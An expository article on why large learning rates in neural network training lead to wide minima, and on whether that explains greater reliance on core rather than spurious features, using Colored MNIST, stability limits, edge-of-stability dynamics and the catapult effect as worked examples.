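# Large learning rates, wide minima and the use of core features in neural networks

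## Minima, learning rates, and core and spurious features

A neural network is a function with a very large number of adjustable parameters, called weights. Training changes the weights step by step until the network's outputs fit a set of labelled examples, and the learning rate sets the size of each step. The learning rate affects both how fast training goes and which of many possible solutions it reaches. Networks trained with large learning rates tend to end in wide minima, where small changes to the weights don't worsen the fit much. They also tend to rely more on features of the input that keep predicting the label in new data, and less on features that predict it only by coincidence in the training set. It is an open question whether these two tendencies are related.

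Colored MNIST is a toy benchmark that shows how a coincidence in the training set can affect a neural network. MNIST is a standard collection of handwritten digits, with 60,000 images for training and 10,000 for testing. In the coloured version, each digit has its own colour, which appears in most training images of that digit. The task is still to name the digit. In *Large Learning Rates Simultaneously Achieve Robustness to Spurious Correlations and Compressibility*, Barsbey, Prieto and colleagues (2025) match the colour to the digit in 97.5% of training images. The other 2.5%, about 1,500 images, have the colour of a different digit.

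One network could classify all 60,000 images by shape. Another could classify 58,500 of them by colour and memorise the 1,500 exceptions. Both would reach 100% training accuracy. An ordinary test set, with the same link between colour and digit, would hardly separate them either, since colour alone gives the right answer 97.5% of the time. The difference appears only on test images where every digit comes equally often in all ten colours. On those images, the shape network does about as well as before, while the colour network is right about 10% of the time.

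Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues (2020), in *An Investigation of Why Overparameterization Exacerbates Spurious Correlations*, describe the same two solutions for large networks in general. They use "memorizing" informally to mean that a network fits the exceptions in training through patterns that fail on new examples of the same kind. *Uncovering Memorization Effect in the Presence of Spurious Correlations* (2025) provides some evidence that this happens in identifiable parts of a network. It reports neurons that matter a great deal for training accuracy on the exceptions and very little for accuracy on the majority.

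Real networks usually fall somewhere between the two extremes. In *Learning from Failure*, Nam, Cha and colleagues (2020) measured accuracy on colour-balanced test images. It was 96.41% when colour and digit were not linked in training, 77.63% when they agreed 95% of the time, 50.34% at 99% agreement and 35.34% at 99.5%. Reliance on colour therefore grows as the exceptions get rarer. At 99% agreement, the network scored 44.83% on the nine tenths of test images with a misleading colour, which implies close to 100% on the tenth where the colour happened to match.

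### The training loss and the update

For a single image, the loss $\ell$ measures how bad the network's prediction is. The usual choice for classification is cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability that the network assigns to the correct label. The training loss is the average over all $n$ training examples, as a function of the weights $w$:

$$L(w) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell\big(y_i, f_w(x_i)\big)$$

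Here $x_i$ is an input, $y_i$ its label and $f_w$ the network with weights $w$. The gradient $\nabla L(w)$ is a list of slopes, one for each weight, and each slope gives the rate at which the loss rises as that weight increases. To lower the loss, an algorithm moves the weights against the gradient. Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) estimates the gradient from a small random sample of the training set, the batch $\Omega_t$, and makes the update

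$$w_{t+1} = w_t - \eta\,\frac{1}{b}\sum_{i\in\Omega_t} \nabla \ell\big(y_i, f_{w_t}(x_i)\big)$$

where $b$ is the number of examples in the batch and $\eta$ is the learning rate, or step size. Barsbey and colleagues use batches of 100 on Colored MNIST. One pass through the training set then takes 600 updates, and an average batch contains two or three images with a misleading colour. If the batch is the entire training set, the randomness disappears and the method is plain (full-batch) gradient descent. Hardly anyone trains networks that way in practice, but it is easier to analyse.

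### Sharp and wide minima

The gradient gives the slope of the loss. Its curvature is in the Hessian, the matrix $H$ of second derivatives, whose entry in row $i$ and column $j$ gives the rate at which the slope for weight $i$ changes as weight $j$ moves. An eigenvector of $H$ is a direction in the space of weights, and its eigenvalue is the curvature of the loss along that direction. At a minimum $w^*$ the gradient is zero, so for a small displacement $\delta$ the curvature alone determines how much the loss rises:

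$$L(w^* + \delta) \approx L(w^*) + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\delta^{\top} H\,\delta$$

Sharpness here means the largest eigenvalue of $H$, unless a passage names another measure. Cohen, Kaur and colleagues (2021) use the word this way in *Gradient Descent on Neural Networks Typically Occurs at the Edge of Stability*, and say they do not claim that this quantity is connected to performance on new data. Other authors use the word more loosely. In *On Large-Batch Training for Deep Learning*, Keskar, Nocedal and colleagues (2016) measure the largest rise in loss within a small box around the solution, which is related to the largest eigenvalue if the box is small enough. A minimum is wide, or flat, if the loss rises slowly around it.

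Two parabolas illustrate the idea for a single weight $w$. Both have the form $L(w) = \tfrac{1}{2}aw^2$, one with curvature $a = 1$ and the other with $a = 20$, and both reach their minimum loss of zero at $w = 0$.

| Distance from the minimum | Loss, wide parabola ($a = 1$) | Loss, sharp parabola ($a = 20$) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.1 | 0.005 | 0.1 |
| 0.5 | 0.125 | 2.5 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 10 |

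A wide minimum and a sharp one can have the same loss, so two networks can fit the training data equally well and still differ greatly in sharpness.

In a network with many weights, a "sharp" minimum is usually sharp in only a few directions. Placed at right angles, the two parabolas form a valley with curvature 20 across and 1 along, and its sharpness is 20 however small the curvature along it. Keskar and colleagues found that around the sharp minima of real networks, the loss similarly rose steeply only within a small subspace, for instance 5% of the whole, and was fairly flat in most other directions.

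The word "minimum" is also used a little loosely. Barsbey and colleagues stop most training runs when the network classifies every training example correctly, although the cross-entropy loss can still fall. The comparison depends on the curvature at the low-loss point where training stopped.

### Core and spurious features

Shape and colour are both properties of the image, and both predict the label in training. What separates them is what happens when the data change. Barsbey and colleagues split the input into two parts, $x = (x^c, x^s)$, and compare the training distribution with the test distribution:

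$$p_{\text{train}}(x^c \mid y) = p_{\text{test}}(x^c \mid y), \qquad p_{\text{train}}(x^s \mid y) \neq p_{\text{test}}(x^s \mid y)$$

The part $x^c$ holds the core features and $x^s$ the spurious ones. In Colored MNIST, images of a seven have the same mix of shapes in training and test, but the mix of colours changes. In training, 97.5% of sevens share one colour, while only 10% have that colour in a balanced test set. Under this definition, a feature is spurious relative to a particular pair of distributions. *Simple and Fast Group Robustness by Automatic Feature Reweighting* (2023) instead defines an attribute as spurious if it correlates with the label but has no causal relation to it. Under both definitions, colour is the spurious feature in Colored MNIST.

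Barsbey and colleagues add two assumptions. The first is that the core feature determines the label completely, while the spurious feature is right only most of the time. The second is that the core feature is harder to learn. The second assumption matters because Nam and colleagues found that a spurious correlation did harm only when the spurious feature was the easier one to learn. When they reversed the task, so that the network had to predict the colour and the digit was the spurious feature, accuracy was 99.97%, against 100% without the correlation.

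An example is bias-aligned if the spurious feature points to its correct label, and bias-conflicting if it points to a wrong one. A red seven is bias-aligned if red is the usual colour of sevens, and a red four is then bias-conflicting. Two measures of accuracy use this distinction:

- Unbiased test accuracy is accuracy on test data where the spurious feature carries no information about the label. Nam and colleagues get such data by including equally many examples of every combination of digit and colour.
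- Worst-group accuracy is the lowest accuracy over all groups, where a group is one combination of label and spurious feature.

Researchers often use worst-group accuracy for photographs, where some combinations of features are scarce. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019) introduced the Waterbirds dataset in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*. The task is to tell waterbirds from landbirds, and waterbirds usually appear against water and landbirds against land. Only 56 of the 4,795 training images show a waterbird on land. A standard network reached 100% accuracy on every group in training. In testing, its average accuracy of 97.3% concealed an accuracy of 60.0% on its worst group.

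### Weights, representation and function

Width and core feature use are hard to relate, largely because they are properties of different objects. Width is a property of the weights, while accuracy under a shift in the data is a property of the function that maps images to labels. The representation lies between the weights and the function. It consists of the penultimate layer's activations for a given input, which the last layer turns into a score for each class.

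Barsbey and colleagues describe the representation mainly by the class-selectivity index (CSI). For one neuron,

$$\text{CSI} = \rho_{\max}\,\frac{\pi_{\max} - \pi_{-\max}}{\pi_{\max} + \pi_{-\max} + \epsilon}$$

where $\pi_{\max}$ is the neuron's mean activation on the class that excites it most, $\pi_{-\max}$ its mean activation on the remaining classes, $\rho_{\max}$ the share of images from the preferred class on which the neuron is active at all, and $\epsilon$ a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. Suppose a neuron has mean activation 2 on sevens and 0.5 on the other digits, and is active on 90% of sevens. Its CSI is then $0.9 \times 1.5/2.5 = 0.54$. The index has to come from unbiased data. On the training images a neuron that responds only to the colour of sevens would look highly selective for sevens. Averaged over neurons, the CSI serves as the measure of core feature use,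 and the same formula with colours in place of digits gives the bias-selectivity index (BSI). Another property of the representation is sparsity, the share of activations that are exactly zero.

| Property of | Example | What one needs to measure it |
|---|---|---|
| the weights | sharpness | the training data |
| the representation | CSI, BSI, sparsity | unbiased data; for BSI also labels of the spurious feature |
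| the function | unbiased or worst-group accuracy | test data with known spurious features |

A wide minimum, a selective representation and good accuracy on unbiased data are separate properties of a network, and evidence for one is not automatically evidence for another. Qiu, Kuang and Goel (2024), in *Complexity Matters*, trained small networks on strings of plus and minus ones with a hard core feature and an easier spurious one. After a network had learned the core feature well, its representation still contained the spurious feature. They also found that retraining only the last layer on balanced data, which leaves the representation unchanged, made networks more robust, chiefly because it shrank the last layer's weights on the neurons that carried the spurious feature.

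### The claim and three ways to read it

Barsbey and colleagues' main result concerns the learning rate. On Colored MNIST, for example, unbiased test accuracy for one common image network ranged from about 68% to about 92% as they varied only the learning rate. Their claim about the width of minima is more modest. In the supplement, they report "initial evidence" of an association between the wide minima reached with large learning rates and greater use of core features. This evidence comes from a picture of the loss landscape around a few trained networks. They leave the interaction between properties of the weights and properties of the representation to future work.

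A real link between wide minima and core feature use would be useful because measuring sharpness does not require labels of spurious features. Most methods for making networks robust to these features need such labels for at least some of the data, as *Simple and Fast Group Robustness by Automatic Feature Reweighting* points out, and the labels are expensive. But an association between width and core feature use is compatible with at least three causal explanations, which have different practical consequences.

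Wide minima might cause networks to use core features. A network that classifies by colour and memorises 1,500 exceptions may need finely tuned weights, so that a small shift in them ruins its answers on the exceptions, while a network that classifies by shape may tolerate the same shift. A training method that cannot settle in sharp minima would then rule out the colour solution. Keskar and colleagues make a similar but more general argument that wide minima take less precision to specify, and that simpler descriptions tend to generalise better. If this explanation is right, any method that finds wide minima should increase core feature use, even at a small learning rate.

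Learning core features could also be the cause of wide minima. A network that has learned shape has little left to memorise, which may make its loss surface flatter. If so, anything that promotes core features, such as removing the link between colour and label from the training data, should also widen the minimum at an unchanged learning rate. Searching for flat minima directly might then not help, though sharpness might still be a warning sign that a network relies on spurious features.

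The learning rate might instead affect the width of minima and the use of core features by separate routes. Barsbey and colleagues propose that large learning rates promote core feature use through large losses on bias-conflicting examples, a mechanism that does not require wide minima. If the routes are separate, width and core feature use would rise together when the learning rate is varied, but their association should weaken or vanish among networks trained at the same learning rate.

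A recent result is some evidence against wide minima as the cause of core feature use. Mirzaie, Alipanah and colleagues (2026), in *Implicit Regularization of SGD Reduces Shortcut Learning*, report that larger learning rates and smaller batches both reduce reliance on spurious features under SGD, but that full-batch gradient descent does not bring the same benefit and may even increase that reliance. Cohen and colleagues found the tightest relation between learning rate and sharpness in full-batch gradient descent, where sharpness stops rising at a lower level when the learning rate is larger. If limiting sharpness were enough to make networks use core features, large learning rates should help there too. The comparison is suggestive at best because the two groups used different networks and data, and wide minima may still contribute in combination with the randomness of small batches.

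## Why a large learning rate ends in a wide minimum

Gradient descent can settle in a minimum only if the curvature there is small enough for its learning rate. A parabolic loss with a single weight is enough to derive this limit.

### The stability limit

For the parabola $L(w) = \tfrac{1}{2}\lambda w^2$, with curvature $\lambda$, the gradient is $\lambda w$, so one step of gradient descent gives

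$$w_{t+1} = w_t - \eta\lambda w_t = (1 - \eta\lambda)\,w_t$$

Each step multiplies the distance from the minimum by $1 - \eta\lambda$. If $\eta\lambda$ is below 1, the weight approaches the minimum from one side. Between 1 and 2 the factor is negative but smaller than 1 in size, so the weight overshoots and lands on the other side, closer than before. Above 2, every overshoot is larger than the last, and the weight moves away however close it started. Gradient descent therefore stays near the minimum only if

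$$\lambda < \frac{2}{\eta}$$

A learning rate of 0.001 allows curvature up to 2,000, while a learning rate of 0.1 allows only 20.

With many weights, this rule applies separately along each eigenvector of the Hessian, using the curvature in that direction. Cohen and colleagues give the example of a valley with curvature 20 across and 1 along. At $\eta = 0.09$, each step multiplies the distance across the valley by −0.8, so about a tenth of it remains after ten steps. At $\eta = 0.11$, the factor is −1.2 and the distance grows about sixfold in ten steps, although the weights still converge along the valley. One direction that is too sharp is enough to make gradient descent leave the minimum, so the largest eigenvalue is the natural measure of sharpness here.

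The limit of $2/\eta$ applies to plain gradient descent. Many training runs use momentum, which adds a fraction $\beta$ of the previous step to the next one. Cohen and colleagues derive limits of $(2+2\beta)/\eta$ for Polyak's classical momentum and $(2+2\beta)/(\eta(1+2\beta))$ for Nesterov's variant. With $\beta = 0.9$ and $\eta = 0.1$, the limits are 38 and about 13.6.

In a large network, many settings of the weights fit the training data equally well, and the limit on sharpness rules some of them out. *A New Algorithmic Approach for Finding Flat Minima* (Caporali, Altschuler and Hanin, 2026) gives an example with two weights. The network multiplies its input by $w_1 w_2$, and the correct product is 1. The loss $\tfrac{1}{2}(w_1 w_2 - 1)^2$ is zero everywhere on the curve $w_1 w_2 = 1$, and the sharpness there is $w_1^2 + w_2^2$. It is 2 at (1, 1), about 16 at (4, 0.25) and about 25 at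 (5, 0.2). With $\eta = 0.1$, gradient descent can settle at the first two points but not at the third. The network computes the same function at all three points, so in this example the learning rate can change the width of the minimum without changing the network's answers.

### Small batches tighten the limit

Under SGD, the curvature differs from batch to batch because some training examples have higher curvature than others. *How SGD Selects the Global Minima in Over-parameterized Learning* (Wu, Ma and E, 2018) showed that whether SGD can stay at a minimum depends on both the minimum's sharpness and its non-uniformity, which measures how much the curvature varies between examples.

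The single weight again shows why. Suppose every training example has its minimum at $w = 0$, but the curvatures vary between examples, with mean $\lambda$ and variance $s^2$. A random batch of $b$ examples (drawn with replacement) multiplies $w$ by one minus $\eta$ times the average curvature in that batch. The expected square of this factor is

$$(1-\eta\lambda)^2 + \frac{\eta^2 s^2}{b}$$

The expected squared distance from the minimum shrinks only if this is below 1, which means

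$$\eta < \frac{2\lambda}{\lambda^2 + s^2/b}$$

If all examples have the same curvature, $s$ is zero and the earlier limit applies. But suppose that 97.5% of examples have curvature 5 and 2.5% have curvature 205. The average is 10, the same as if every example had curvature 10.

| Batch size | Largest stable $\eta$, uneven curvature | Largest stable $\eta$, equal curvature |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.019 | 0.2 |
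| 10 | 0.101 | 0.2 |
| 100 | 0.182 | 0.2 |
| entire training set | 0.2 | 0.2 |

The pattern also holds with more than one weight. *Exact Mean Square Linear Stability Analysis for SGD* (2023) proves that smaller batches can only lower the largest stable learning rate, and that at moderate batch sizes this threshold is already close to that of full-batch gradient descent. In its analysis, SGD with batch size $b$ has the same threshold as a method that takes a step on a single example with a probability of roughly $1/b$ and a full-batch step otherwise.

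Noise can also make stability depend on the curvature in the remaining directions. According to *The Implicit Regularization of Dynamical Stability in Stochastic Gradient Descent* (2023), a minimum that is linearly stable for SGD has a Hessian trace of at most $2/\eta$. The trace is the sum of all the eigenvalues, so this is stricter than the same limit on the largest one. The bound has to loosen as batches grow, since full-batch gradient descent can stay at any minimum whose largest eigenvalue is below $2/\eta$.

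*Towards a Mathematical Understanding of Neural Network-Based Machine Learning* (2020) describes an experiment in which researchers trained a network on FashionMNIST, a set of small images of clothing. They used full-batch gradient descent until the network had nearly converged, then switched to SGD. The weights left the minimum they were approaching and converged to another with slightly lower test error. The first minimum was stable for gradient descent but unstable for SGD.

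Non-uniformity might help explain why Mirzaie and colleagues found that large learning rates reduce reliance on spurious features under SGD but not under full-batch gradient descent. A network that classifies by colour and memorises the exceptions could plausibly have much higher curvature on the exceptions than on the majority. Small batches would then make this solution unstable at learning rates where it could remain stable under full-batch gradient descent. This is a conjecture, and the table suggests the effect may be small at the batch size of 100 that Barsbey and colleagues used on Colored MNIST.

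### Training runs into the limit

This limit matters in practice because full-batch gradient descent on neural networks usually comes near it, as Cohen and colleagues found. As long as the sharpness is below $2/\eta$, it tends to keep rising, which they call progressive sharpening. When they simulated training VGG, a standard image network, on CIFAR-10 photographs with infinitely small steps, the sharpness rose from 6.3 at the start to a peak of 2,227.6.

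Keeping this network's sharpness below the limit throughout training would require a learning rate under 0.0009 and at least 16,622 steps. Cohen and colleagues trained it in 329 steps at a learning rate of 0.16, for which the limit is 12.5. Any practical learning rate for such a network therefore brings its sharpness to the limit. Sharpness rose less in wider or shallower networks and on easier tasks. Cohen and colleagues say they do not know why it rises.

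In one run with $\eta = 0.01$, the sharpness reached $2/\eta = 200$ and the weights began to oscillate along the sharpest direction with growing swings, as they would on a parabola. About 215 steps later, the training loss jumped. On a parabola the run would have diverged, but here the loss came down again and kept falling overall, with many short rises, while the sharpness hovered at or just above $2/\eta$. Cohen and colleagues call this regime the edge of stability. They found it in fully connected and convolutional networks, with both squared error and cross-entropy, and in a small Transformer trained on text. With momentum, the sharpness levelled off at the momentum limits instead.

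Their most direct evidence that the learning rate limits the sharpness comes from lowering the learning rate during training. They trained a network at $\eta = 2/200$ until its sharpness levelled off at 200, then cut the learning rate to $2/300$ at step 6,000. The sharpness immediately began to rise and stopped only at the new limit of 300. For many networks, runs at different learning rates also followed nearly the same path until each reached its own limit. In those networks, a larger learning rate makes training leave the common path earlier, while the sharpness is still low.

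Under SGD, the sharpness does not always settle, and no formula predicts its level from the learning rate and batch size. Large steps and small batches still lead to flatter regions, however. Cohen and colleagues describe an experiment in which Jastrzębski and co-workers removed the part of each SGD update along the sharpest direction. The sharpness then rose further than usual, which suggests that movement in this direction restrains it under SGD too.

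### How the sharpness comes back down

On a parabola, the oscillation keeps growing because the curvature is the same everywhere. A network's curvature varies with its weights, and *Self-Stabilization* (Damian, Nichani and Lee, 2022) shows that this variation is enough to keep gradient descent from diverging.

When the weights bounce at a distance $x$ from the floor of a valley with sharpness $S$, the bouncing adds about $\tfrac{1}{2}Sx^2$ to the loss. This addition is smaller where the valley is wider, so the negative gradient includes a push towards lower sharpness, equal to $-\tfrac{1}{2}x^2\nabla S$, where $\nabla S$ points in the direction in which sharpness rises fastest. The push comes from the cubic term in the Taylor expansion of the loss, which a parabola lacks. It grows with the square of $x$, so it is negligible while the oscillation is small.

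Let $y$ be the amount by which the sharpness exceeds $2/\eta$. Putting a curvature of $2/\eta + y$ into the rule for the parabola gives the first of two equations, and the push along $-\nabla S$ gives the second:

$$x_{t+1} \approx -(1+\eta y_t)\,x_t, \qquad y_{t+1} \approx y_t + \eta\alpha - \tfrac{1}{2}\eta\beta\,x_t^2$$

The constant $\alpha = -\nabla L\cdot\nabla S$ is the strength of progressive sharpening, and $\beta = \|\nabla S\|^2$ is the strength of the restoring push. The two equations produce a cycle of four stages:

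1. While $x$ is small, the sharpness rises by $\eta\alpha$ per step and eventually passes $2/\eta$.
2. The oscillation grows. With $\eta = 0.01$ and a sharpness of 205, each swing is 5% larger than the last, so the swings double in about 14 steps.
3. Once $|x|$ exceeds $\sqrt{2\alpha/\beta}$, the restoring push is stronger than progressive sharpening, and the sharpness falls.
4. Below $2/\eta$ the oscillation dies down. At a sharpness of 195 each swing is 5% smaller than the last. The restoring push fades with it, and the sharpness starts to rise again.

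After a change of variables these are the equations of a predator-prey model, in which two populations rise and fall in turn. Meanwhile, gradient descent continues to lower the loss in all the other directions. Damian and colleagues conclude that its path stays close to that of a method which minimises the loss under an explicit constraint:

$$\min_w L(w) \quad \text{subject to} \quad S(w) \le \frac{2}{\eta}$$

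So a large learning rate acts like a tight constraint on sharpness, although nothing in the update rule mentions sharpness.

The analysis assumes that progressive sharpening continues along the constrained path and that only one eigenvalue is unstable at a time, with the second-largest clearly below $2/\eta$. The second assumption does not always hold in practice. Cohen and colleagues found that the next few eigenvalues also rose and levelled off near $2/\eta$.

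*Understanding Optimization in Deep Learning with Central Flows* (2024), by Cohen, Damian and others, describes the net effect of the oscillations directly. It replaces the zigzag path of an optimiser with a smooth curve, called the central flow, that follows the path's average over time. The curve's equation includes the effect of the oscillations explicitly, so one can work out where training is heading without following every bounce. In the paper's experiments, these curves accurately predicted the long-term paths of real networks. But they take so much computation that they are feasible only for small networks and datasets. Their accuracy also falls as the learning rate grows and is lower for cross-entropy than for squared error, and they may fail for networks with ReLU units, which set negative inputs to zero. Experiments on spurious features often combine large learning rates with cross-entropy,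 and the theory is less accurate under both conditions.

### Starting above the limit

So far, training has approached the sharpness limit from below, but with a large enough learning rate the network is already above it at its random starting point. Lewkowycz, Bahri and colleagues (2020), in *The large learning rate phase of deep learning*, studied this case with a small solvable model. The model is a linear network with one hidden layer of $n$ neurons, trained with squared error on a single example with input 1 and label 0. Its output is $f = u\cdot v/\sqrt{n}$, where $u$ and $v$ are the weights of the two layers, and the loss is $f^2/2$.

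They measure curvature by $\lambda$, the largest eigenvalue of the neural tangent kernel. The kernel is a matrix that records how strongly the outputs on different training examples respond to the same changes in the weights. In wide networks its largest eigenvalue is similar to that of the Hessian. In the small model, $\lambda = (\|u\|^2 + \|v\|^2)/n$, and gradient descent follows two exact equations:

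$$f_{t+1} = (1 - \eta\lambda_t)\,f_t + \frac{\eta^2}{n}\,f_t^3, \qquad \lambda_{t+1} = \lambda_t - (4 - \eta\lambda_t)\,\frac{\eta f_t^2}{n}$$

When $f^2/n$ is tiny, the first equation is the rule for the parabola and $\lambda$ hardly changes. With $\eta\lambda$ between 2 and 4, the output grows at first. But $4 - \eta\lambda$ is positive, so the curvature falls at every step, and it falls quickly once $f^2/n$ is no longer tiny. The table shows the values the equations give for $n = 1{,}000$ and $\eta = 1.5$, starting from $f = 1$ and $\lambda = 2$. The limit $2/\eta$ is 1.33.

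| Step | Loss | Curvature $\lambda$ |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | 2.00 |
| 2 | 7.9 | 1.99 |
| 4 | 99 | 1.87 |
| 5 | 185 | 1.52 |
| 6 | 37 | 0.56 |
| 7 | 3.8 | 0.22 |

The loss first grows more than three-hundredfold, which moves the weights into a much flatter region, where training converges. Lewkowycz and colleagues call this the catapult effect. In the model, it occurs when the learning rate is between $2/\lambda_0$ and $4/\lambda_0$, where $\lambda_0$ is the curvature $\lambda$ at the start of training. Below this range, $\lambda$ stays nearly constant, and above it, training diverges.

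Experiments with deeper, nonlinear networks on MNIST and CIFAR-10 largely matched these predictions. The curvature fell below $2/\eta$, and the initial rise in loss lasted fewer than ten steps. ReLU networks trained without diverging at learning rates up to about $12/\lambda_0$, higher than the model predicts. The mechanism does not depend on the randomness of small batches, which earlier explanations of flat minima relied on.

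The theory and these experiments all use squared error. *Implicit bias of deep linear networks in the large learning rate phase* (2020) also finds a catapult with logistic and exponential losses, under certain conditions on how separable the two classes are, and training again ends in flatter minima. Its theory covers only linear networks and full-batch training.

Cohen and colleagues suggest that the edge of stability can be seen as an endless series of tiny catapults. In both cases, the oscillation grows until it moves the weights to a place where the loss has less curvature. The accompanying spikes in loss may also change which features a network learns, independently of the minimum's width.

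### A ceiling on sharpness

The stability limit excludes minima that are too sharp. It does not pick the flattest of those that remain. MacDonald and Vidal (2026), in *Dynamics of Gradient Descent with Large Step Size Near a Manifold*, make this precise for training that starts near the flattest minima. While the weights oscillate, they also drift along the surface of minima towards lower sharpness, at a speed proportional to the square of the oscillation. When the oscillation dies out, so does the drift. What happens next depends on the sharpness $\lambda_*$ of the flattest minima:

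- If $\eta$ is slightly below $2/\lambda_*$, gradient descent converges quickly to a minimum that is not the flattest.
- If $\eta$ equals $2/\lambda_*$, it converges to a flattest minimum, but slowly.
- If $\eta$ is slightly above $2/\lambda_*$, it ends up jumping back and forth between two points forever.

In the example with two weights, $\lambda_*$ is 2 and the critical learning rate is 1. At $\eta = 0.1$, gradient descent can stop anywhere on the curve where the sharpness is below 20. The theorems assume squared error, a network that can fit its targets exactly, and minima that form a smooth surface. They also require that the largest eigenvalue is distinct from the second near the flattest minima, that sharpness rises in every direction along the surface away from the flattest minima, and that two further technical conditions hold.

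How close the sharpness gets to the ceiling depends on the problem. Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2022) note in *Understanding Edge-of-Stability Training Dynamics with a Minimalist Example* that deep networks at the edge of stability finish with a sharpness just below $2/\eta$, while matrix factorisation and two-layer networks often finish further below it. The sharpness also does not have to fall during training. When Caporali and colleagues trained a ReLU network with SGD at a fixed learning rate of 0.06, the sharpness of the loss on validation data stayed about constant. It fell only after they switched to a rule that keeps adjusting the step size to about $2/\lambda$.

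If two learning rates are both small enough that the sharpness never reaches $2/\eta$, full-batch gradient descent follows nearly the same path with both, at least in the networks where Cohen and colleagues found a common path. The minima should then be about equally wide, so a difference in core feature use between the two runs would need an explanation other than width.

The limit also changes with the optimiser. Adaptive methods such as Adam divide each weight's step by an estimate of how large its recent gradients have been. If $P$ is the diagonal matrix of these divisors, the update on a quadratic loss multiplies the error by $I - \eta P^{-1}H$ instead of $I - \eta H$. With fixed divisors and no momentum, the stability condition becomes

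$$\lambda_{\max}(P^{-1}H) < \frac{2}{\eta}$$

With an adaptive optimiser such as Adam, a direction with curvature 2,000 and a divisor of 100 behaves like one with curvature 20. The optimiser can therefore stay in a minimum that would be far too sharp for plain gradient descent at the same learning rate. This means we cannot use the $2/\eta$ rule to infer the sharpness of a network trained with Adam from its learning rate.

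Cohen and colleagues found that with cross-entropy, the sharpness usually drops at the end of training, even when the learning rate is too small for the sharpness ever to have reached the limit. It drops because cross-entropy has very little curvature once the network is confident in its correct answers. A low final sharpness can therefore result from this confidence as well as from a large learning rate.

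### Can SGD move towards sharper minima?

Xu, Beneventano and colleagues (2026), in *Does SGD Seek Flatness or Sharpness?*, give a model in which the noise in SGD can favour sharp minima, although many researchers have assumed that it always favours flat ones. The model is a deep linear network trained with squared error on labels from a linear rule plus random noise. They measure sharpness by the trace of the Hessian.

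Their starting point is an earlier result that SGD with a small learning rate approximately minimises

$$F(w) = L(w) + \frac{\eta}{4}\,\mathbb{E}\,\|g_B(w)\|^2$$

where $g_B$ is the gradient on a random batch. As $\eta$ approaches zero, this selects, among all the minima of the loss, those where the batch gradients vary least. With noisy labels they vary even at a minimum, because the network is still wrong on individual examples.

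Low gradient noise does not always mean low sharpness. Near a minimum, the sharpness is the sum of each output's sensitivity to the weights. The gradient noise is the same sum, but with each sensitivity multiplied by the variance of the label noise in that output. If all outputs are equally noisy, the two sums are proportional, and the solution with the least gradient noise is also the flattest. If one output is much noisier, SGD reduces the sensitivity of that output even if this makes other outputs much more sensitive.

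A two-layer network with two inputs and two outputs shows the size of the effect. The correct rule copies the inputs to the outputs, and the noise in the second output has ten times the standard deviation of the noise in the first. At the flattest minimum, both outputs have a sensitivity of 4, so the sharpness is 8 and the gradient noise is $4 + 100\times 4 = 404$. At the minimum the theory predicts, the first output has a sensitivity of about 15.8 and the second about 3.0. The gradient noise falls to about 313, but the sharpness rises to 18.7.

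Xu and colleagues also found sharper solutions in nonlinear networks, including Transformers, when label noise was more uneven. When they switched from SGD to full-batch gradient descent in the linear network, the sharpening stopped, as the theory predicts. The final sharpness in the model does not depend on where training starts. Sharpness rises from a flat start and falls from a sharp one, so its trend during a single run is weak evidence of what SGD favours.

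This doesn't contradict the stability limit, because the theory keeps only the leading effect of a small learning rate and assumes that training is stable. Xu and colleagues say that it cannot explain the edge of stability, and that a very large learning rate might suppress the movement towards sharpness. It is unclear how much the result matters for a benchmark like Colored MNIST, where networks can fit every training label and the batch gradients become small. But it weakens the general claim that SGD noise produces wide minima, since at small learning rates the labels can affect whether the noise moves the network towards sharper or flatter regions.

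### When steps are very large

"Large" has meant different things in different papers. Galli, Fox and colleagues (2026), in *Flatland*, propose a definition based on how fast the gradient changes along the step itself. For weights $w$, let $w_{h} = w - h\nabla L(w)$ be the point that a step of size $h$ would reach, and let

$$c(w) = \sup_{0 < h \le \eta_w} \frac{\|\nabla L(w) - \nabla L(w_h)\|}{\|w - w_h\|}$$

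for some range of step sizes up to $\eta_w$. On a parabola, $c$ is simply the curvature. A step is large if it is at least $1/c$ and if, at that step or within a fixed number of steps after it, some step exceeds $2/c$. Training then repeatedly crosses the stability limit without having to stay above it. The definition assumes only that $c(w)$ is finite for some range of steps at every point. This holds for any twice continuously differentiable loss but can fail for ReLU networks. In the networks that Galli and colleagues checked, it held numerically for ranges up to about 0.1.

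In full-batch training on 5,000 images, doubling or halving the step size according to a test that permits temporary rises in the loss put networks at the edge of stability from the start. With a stricter test that required the loss to fall at every step, the step sizes shrank and the sharpness kept rising.

The larger steps often reduced the sharpness to exactly $2/K$, where $K$ is the number of classes, or 0.2 for ten classes. Galli and colleagues prove that this is the lowest possible value for squared error if the last layer has a bias, a constant added to each output. Changing a bias shifts one output equally for every image, so the loss has curvature $2/K$ in that direction whatever the network has learned.

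Networks that reached the floor within about 100 steps of training got stuck there and classified no better than chance. The gradients in their hidden layers had almost vanished, so these layers could not learn useful features. The networks were stuck at saddles, where the loss curves down in some directions, rather than at minima. When Galli and colleagues kept the step size below $K$, which raises the ceiling $2/\eta$ above the floor $2/K$, many of the failed runs reached a low training loss and better test accuracy. The researchers caution that larger experiments are needed. The stuck networks had the lowest sharpness possible but could use neither core nor spurious features. Low sharpness is therefore informative about feature use only among networks that have fitted the training data.

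## What width measures and whether it predicts generalisation

Researchers first became interested in wide minima because they hoped width would predict generalisation, meaning a network's accuracy on data it has not seen. Most studies test on new examples from the same source as the training data. Some also cover the harder case of core feature use, where the test data differ from the training data.

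### The flat-minima hypothesis

Hochreiter and Schmidhuber argued in 1997 that flat minima correspond to simpler networks, which should overfit less. Ahmed, Sarmah and Dutta (2026), in *Fisher-Geometric Sharpness and the Implicit Bias of SGD Toward Flat Minima*, describe this as a minimum description length argument. By that principle, the best model gives the shortest description of the data, counting the bits for both the model and its errors. In a flat region, rounding the weights heavily doesn't raise the loss much, so they take fewer bits to write down.

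If rounding may raise the loss by at most 0.005, it can move the weight by 0.1 from the minimum of the parabola with curvature 1, but by only 0.022 from the minimum of the one with curvature 20. The sharp minimum therefore needs about 2.2 more bits for this weight. Hochreiter and Schmidhuber also built a training method that searched for flat minima. *A Function-Centric Perspective on Flat and Sharp Minima* (Mason-Williams, Mason-Williams and Yannakoudakis, 2025) reports that this method gave the smallest gap between training and test performance on two-class problems.

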